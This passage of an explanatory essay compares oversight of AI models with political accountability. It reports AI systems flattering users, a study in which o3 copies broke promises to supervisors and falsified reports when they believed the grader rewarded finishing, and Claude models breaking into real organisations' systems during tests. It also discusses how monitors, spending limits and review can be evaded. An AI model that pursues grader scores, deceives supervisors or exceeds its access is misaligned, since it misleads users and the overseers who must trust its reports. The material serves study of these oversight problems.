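### Pleasing the rater

AI models can also learn to please raters instead of serving them well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how such a bias passes from the comparisons to the reward model and then to the AI model.

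Training can make a small bias much larger, just as a party that wins 55 percent of the vote can end up with all the power. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, so that answer scores about 0.2 higher. An AI model that starts by giving each answer half the time will end up favouring the agreeable one by odds of *e*^(0.2/*λ*) to 1, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If *λ* is 0.1, it gives the agreeable answer 88 percent of the time, and if *λ* is 0.05, 98 percent.

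In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

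Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it sided with the users and released the model. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

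Users who rate a chatbot's answers resemble the voters in models of pandering, who judge a decision before they know how it turned out. A user who asks whether her cellar needs a pump may give a thumbs-up to "no, you'll be fine" years before the cellar floods. The comparison is incomplete, because training could have made GPT-4o flatter users more often without the model trying to please anyone or knowing what a rating is.

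Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that take into account their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. Such models are hard to identify because a model aiming for a high score and one aiming to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Voters have the same difficulty telling a good mayor from a bad one who acts like a good one.

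The researchers therefore made copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and was given a coding task that was hard to finish without it. The table shows how often copies of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from the same training run, broke the promise.

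| Version of o3 | Copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing | Copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The pattern was similar when the models decided whether to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the company's leaders, although on some tasks the increase was small or uncertain.

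These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not show how often the released model would have broken a promise. The grader was also a program rather than a person. But the results are evidence that training for high scores can produce a model that pursues the score itself, and such a model might behave quite differently when it appears that nobody is grading it.

### An agent that developers can copy and rewrite

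Voters could never run this experiment on a mayor, because they would need several identical mayors and a way to give them opposite beliefs about what wins elections. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic did this with its model Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model within days, as OpenAI did, whereas voters who regret their choice usually have to wait for the next election.

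Training on ratings also changes an AI model itself, gradually strengthening whatever led to high scores. Losing an election does not change a mayor's aims, so voters have to rely on the threat of removal or find somebody better. Training is therefore closer to selection than to sanctioning, and it works even on a model that does not care whether anyone replaces it. Barro's and Ferejohn's models, in which politicians behave well only to keep their jobs, become more relevant if training happens to produce an AI model that wants approval. Developers may not know that this has happened, whereas voters know that most politicians want to be re-elected.

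Economists use the term "agency rent" for what an agent gains because its principal can't monitor it. The 18 percent of the maximum that mayors kept in the example of Barro's model is an agency rent. AI agents might collect larger rents than human agents because their work is harder to check, or smaller ones because developers can easily make copies of them compete. Existing principal-agent models can't settle this, since their results depend heavily on the details of the task and on what each side knows.

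Principal-agent models are even less informative about the worst dangers. Most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, that the principal is at least as capable as the agent, and that a court will enforce their contract. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI mostly worry that a system will cause harm in a way nobody foresaw, or that nobody will be able to stop it. A model that assumes these things cannot happen provides no evidence that they won't. Adding an unforeseen action to the model would not help much, because the harm would then follow directly from that assumption. The models are most useful for AI systems that people can still correct, because the effects of noise, hidden effort and easily measured tasks have close parallels in those systems.

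### AI that votes on a citizen's behalf

Some people want to use AI to let voters express more of their preferences. Schneier's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* describes an election as a channel that loses most of the information about what citizens want. He and the AI researcher Tantum Collins imagine a device that learns its owner's views and continually votes for her on issues large and small. She would then no longer have to fit all her opinions into one choice between candidates.

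Schneier warns that his own proposal threatens privacy and public debate, and that there is no clear path to it from present institutions. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman raises further objections to a similar proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, in which citizens' personal bots would negotiate laws. Besides processing preferences, politicians find expertise, bargain and exercise judgement. People often form their opinions by arguing with others, so a bot that only records existing opinions may fix them too early. Lechterman also doubts that online behaviour reveals what people really want, because it includes a lot of impulse buying and compulsive scrolling. Thumbs-up ratings have much the same weakness, because users can also give them on impulse.

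The device would also be a new agent for the citizen to supervise. She would have to decide whether it should act as her delegate or her trustee, and if it voted on hundreds of issues a year, she could check only a few of its votes.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this choice matters. They had GPT-4o invent 100 varied American voters, then asked four language models to vote on each person's behalf on a range of policies. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how each outcome would affect the person in the short and long term, and voted for the better one.

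On issues where experts disagree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the position the model took when nobody had asked it to represent anyone:

| Model | Delegate's votes that match the model's own position | Trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On issues where experts mostly agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. This favours trustees less than it seems to, because the models' own positions on these issues already matched the experts'. The trustees may simply have been following the model's opinion again, this time with better results.

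Tariffs do not fit either pattern. Economists largely favour free trade, and all four models gave answers in favour of it when they weren't representing anyone. Yet Fulay and colleagues report that support for higher tariffs rose from 63 to 99 percent when Claude Sonnet acted as a trustee instead of a delegate, and fell from 64 to 3 percent when GPT-4o mini did. The same invented citizens would therefore have voted almost unanimously for or against tariffs, depending on which company's model they had chosen as trustee.

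## Human review of AI systems that act faster than people

Developers do much of the training that uses ratings before an AI model goes into use. After that, the model may work as an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools, and it may take thousands of actions between one human judgement and the next. Wiener worried about this mismatch between the speed of machines and the speed of people.

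Suppose the river town lets an AI agent run its waterworks. The agent schedules repairs, orders parts and pays suppliers, and it takes 6,000 actions in a working day. An engineer who needs two minutes to understand an action can check 240 of them in eight hours, or 4 percent. If she has to approve all 6,000, she has less than five seconds for each. The town could hire 24 more engineers or make the agent wait for her approval, but either would remove much of the benefit it hoped to gain.

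### Before, during or after

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce its risks. The engineer can do this at different times:

| Form of review | When she judges | Nearest political equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before it happens | A council that votes on every contract |
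| Watching and intervening | While the agent works | A court order that halts building work |
| Reviewing afterwards | After many actions | An election |

Reviewing an AI agent's actions afterwards is most like an election when the reviewer gives one verdict on a whole month's work, such as whether to keep the agent. That single verdict covers more than 100,000 actions and comes too late to stop any of them. But the reviewer can do better than a voter because she can look up a single payment and change the agent's instructions the same day.

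Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. Requiring approval for each action can therefore be less strict than it sounds. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An engineer with five seconds per payment, for example, is responsible for every payment she approves but has too little time to check it.

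### Approval without comment

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents make this outcome likely. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan exactly or that code is right if it passes its tests. And people who rarely do a job gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's research, some of it about older kinds of automation, but records of code review show a similar change.

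Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change before they add it to a shared program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines this practice in public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 percent. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line as before. On changes that did show signs of AI use, the number of comments per line was 36 percent of the early-2024 level. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

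*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had asked them to double their output with AI. They did so in ten months, and each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

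Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. AI-written changes also got about 9 percent more human comments than similar changes written by the same people, so reviewers were not just approving them without scrutiny. This is good evidence that a company can cut human review sharply without a surge of obvious failures.

A revert rate can miss many faults, however, because developers revert only the faults they notice and may repair a fault with a new change instead. He and colleagues looked for extra repairs in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found none, but they caution that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all changes rose to 1.8 times theirs.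 A developer who used to make 100 changes, 5 of them reverts, would now make 180, 7 of them reverts, and the rate would fall from 5 to 3.9 percent.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used it to understand a code change or guide their review. That may be unavoidable, but reviewers who rely on an AI model to understand what they are reviewing are a less independent check on AI.

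Attention can fade even when there is little to review. Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors had to comment on only five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The developers used the comments to update the assistant only once. A better interface made the work more interesting, but the tutors still could not tell whether their comments mattered. Voters have a similar reason not to pay attention, since one vote hardly ever decides an election.

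### When people find out

Reviewers who check an AI system's actions afterwards may do so very late. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had found all three by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

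In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had happened in January, but the company missed it in the July search and found it in August. Each test run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours with no human turns, while people took up to seven months to learn what had happened. In one case, a public software library's automatic security removed a model's harmful program after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, and nobody at Anthropic knew until July.

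Reporting laws limit a later delay, the time between a developer learning of an incident and reporting it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. If an incident happened in January and the developer learned of it in August, New York's deadline would fall 12 days before California's, but both would come about seven months after the incident. A developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report, so a short deadline is most useful when developers also have a duty to look for incidents.

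### Why controls that work on people may fail

Reviewers who catch a bad action still need a way to prevent the next one. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines three ways principals control human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) and doubts that any of them will work well on AI.

Profit-sharing and bonuses rely on an agent wanting money, which an AI agent may not. Developers might be able to build in that desire, but an agent that wanted money for itself would have a new reason to cheat its principal. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. A bonus won't help a customer service agent that gives out wrong information because it has never encountered that kind of question.

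Monitoring is expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, is also hard to judge even with a complete record. Asking people to check systems designed to outperform them is also somewhat circular.

A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or damage his reputation. But fines and disgrace may not deter an AI agent, and a business that depends on one may find it too costly to switch off.

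Kolt's point about motivation is weaker for a model that learned to pursue high scores in training, since it would have something to gain from hiding its mistakes. Penalties can still influence the companies that build and use AI agents, and Kolt's proposals include legal liability. He also sees one advantage over human agents, because AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do. In August, Anthropic used such records to find an incident that had happened in January.

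### Limits, undoing, alarms and delays

Limits set in advance work at any speed, because nobody has to react in time. For example, the town might let its agent spend up to €500 without asking. But fixed rules can also help people find ways round them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to show how this can happen when officials inherit an AI-based review system from an earlier government and revise their submissions until they pass. An AI agent might similarly learn to pay a €5,000 bill in ten parts. A daily spending limit would prevent that, though probably not every other way round the rule.

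Making actions reversible gives slow reviewers more time. The town's bank could hold each payment for a day, and the agent could have permission to close valves but not to demolish walls. This helps only if people notice a mistake before its effects spread. For example, removing the harmful program from the software library did not help the 15 systems that had already run it.

Automated checks can direct people to the actions most worth reviewing. Suppose that 6 of the waterworks agent's 6,000 daily actions are harmful. An engineer who checks 240 at random will find a harmful one about every four days. Suppose instead that a program flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 2 percent of the others. She then gets about 125 alerts a day, which take her just over four hours to check and include five or six harmful actions on most days.

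But only about one alert in 23 is genuine, so she may soon start dismissing alerts as quickly as she used to approve payments. Kolt points out that if the checking program is itself an AI model, it can fail in the same ways as the agent, and people may rely on the agent more because it seems to be monitored. She should therefore spend some of the time she has saved checking actions that the program did not flag.

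The town can also slow the agent down when the stakes are high. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require human supervision for riskier ones, and leave the final decision to people in the most dangerous cases. The agent might order bolts by itself and propose a maintenance schedule, while the engineer decides when to open the sluice gates. However, somebody has to sort the tasks correctly beforehand, and if the river rises overnight, waiting for the engineer to wake up may be riskier than letting the agent act.

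Bodkin and colleagues propose slowing AI research whenever people no longer understand it. An independent auditor would pick a piece of the research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and release nothing that depended on it, until they could explain it. Like Brazil's audits of its mayors, this would rely on sampling. If a team did not understand 20 of its 100 projects, auditing 10 at random would uncover at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. If it did not understand just one, the audits would miss it 90 percent of the time. The method is better at exposing a team that often fails to examine its work than at finding a single dangerous change. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety rules for advanced AI that require such a test.

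### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Liu and Xu want people to decide when lives are at stake, but some people in the AI industry think those are the decisions to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that many at Anthropic hold a version of this view. According to her sources, some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems, AI far more capable than people. Like advocates of self-driving cars, they reason that insisting on human control is irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths.

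Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that many people who work on AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", but supports using computers to strengthen human brains.

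Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that greater efficiency does not justify rule by AI, just as it does not justify autocracy. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a drug. He also said that companies may need to slow down or stop when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision.

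In the same post, Amodei accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

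Maskin and Tirole argue for leaving technical decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove, but in their model voters know what share of those officials have the same preferences as they do. Nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligent AI, so the argument does not readily extend to handing decisions over to it. A town that did so might be unable to take those decisions back if it had misjudged the AI.

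Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single drug or car journey, but harder to maintain when an agent completes thousands of tasks that nobody has time to judge. Each repair the waterworks agent schedules is only a task, but over a year those repairs determine which streets are safest from flooding. If the engineer approves each one in five seconds, the agent has in effect made that decision for the town.
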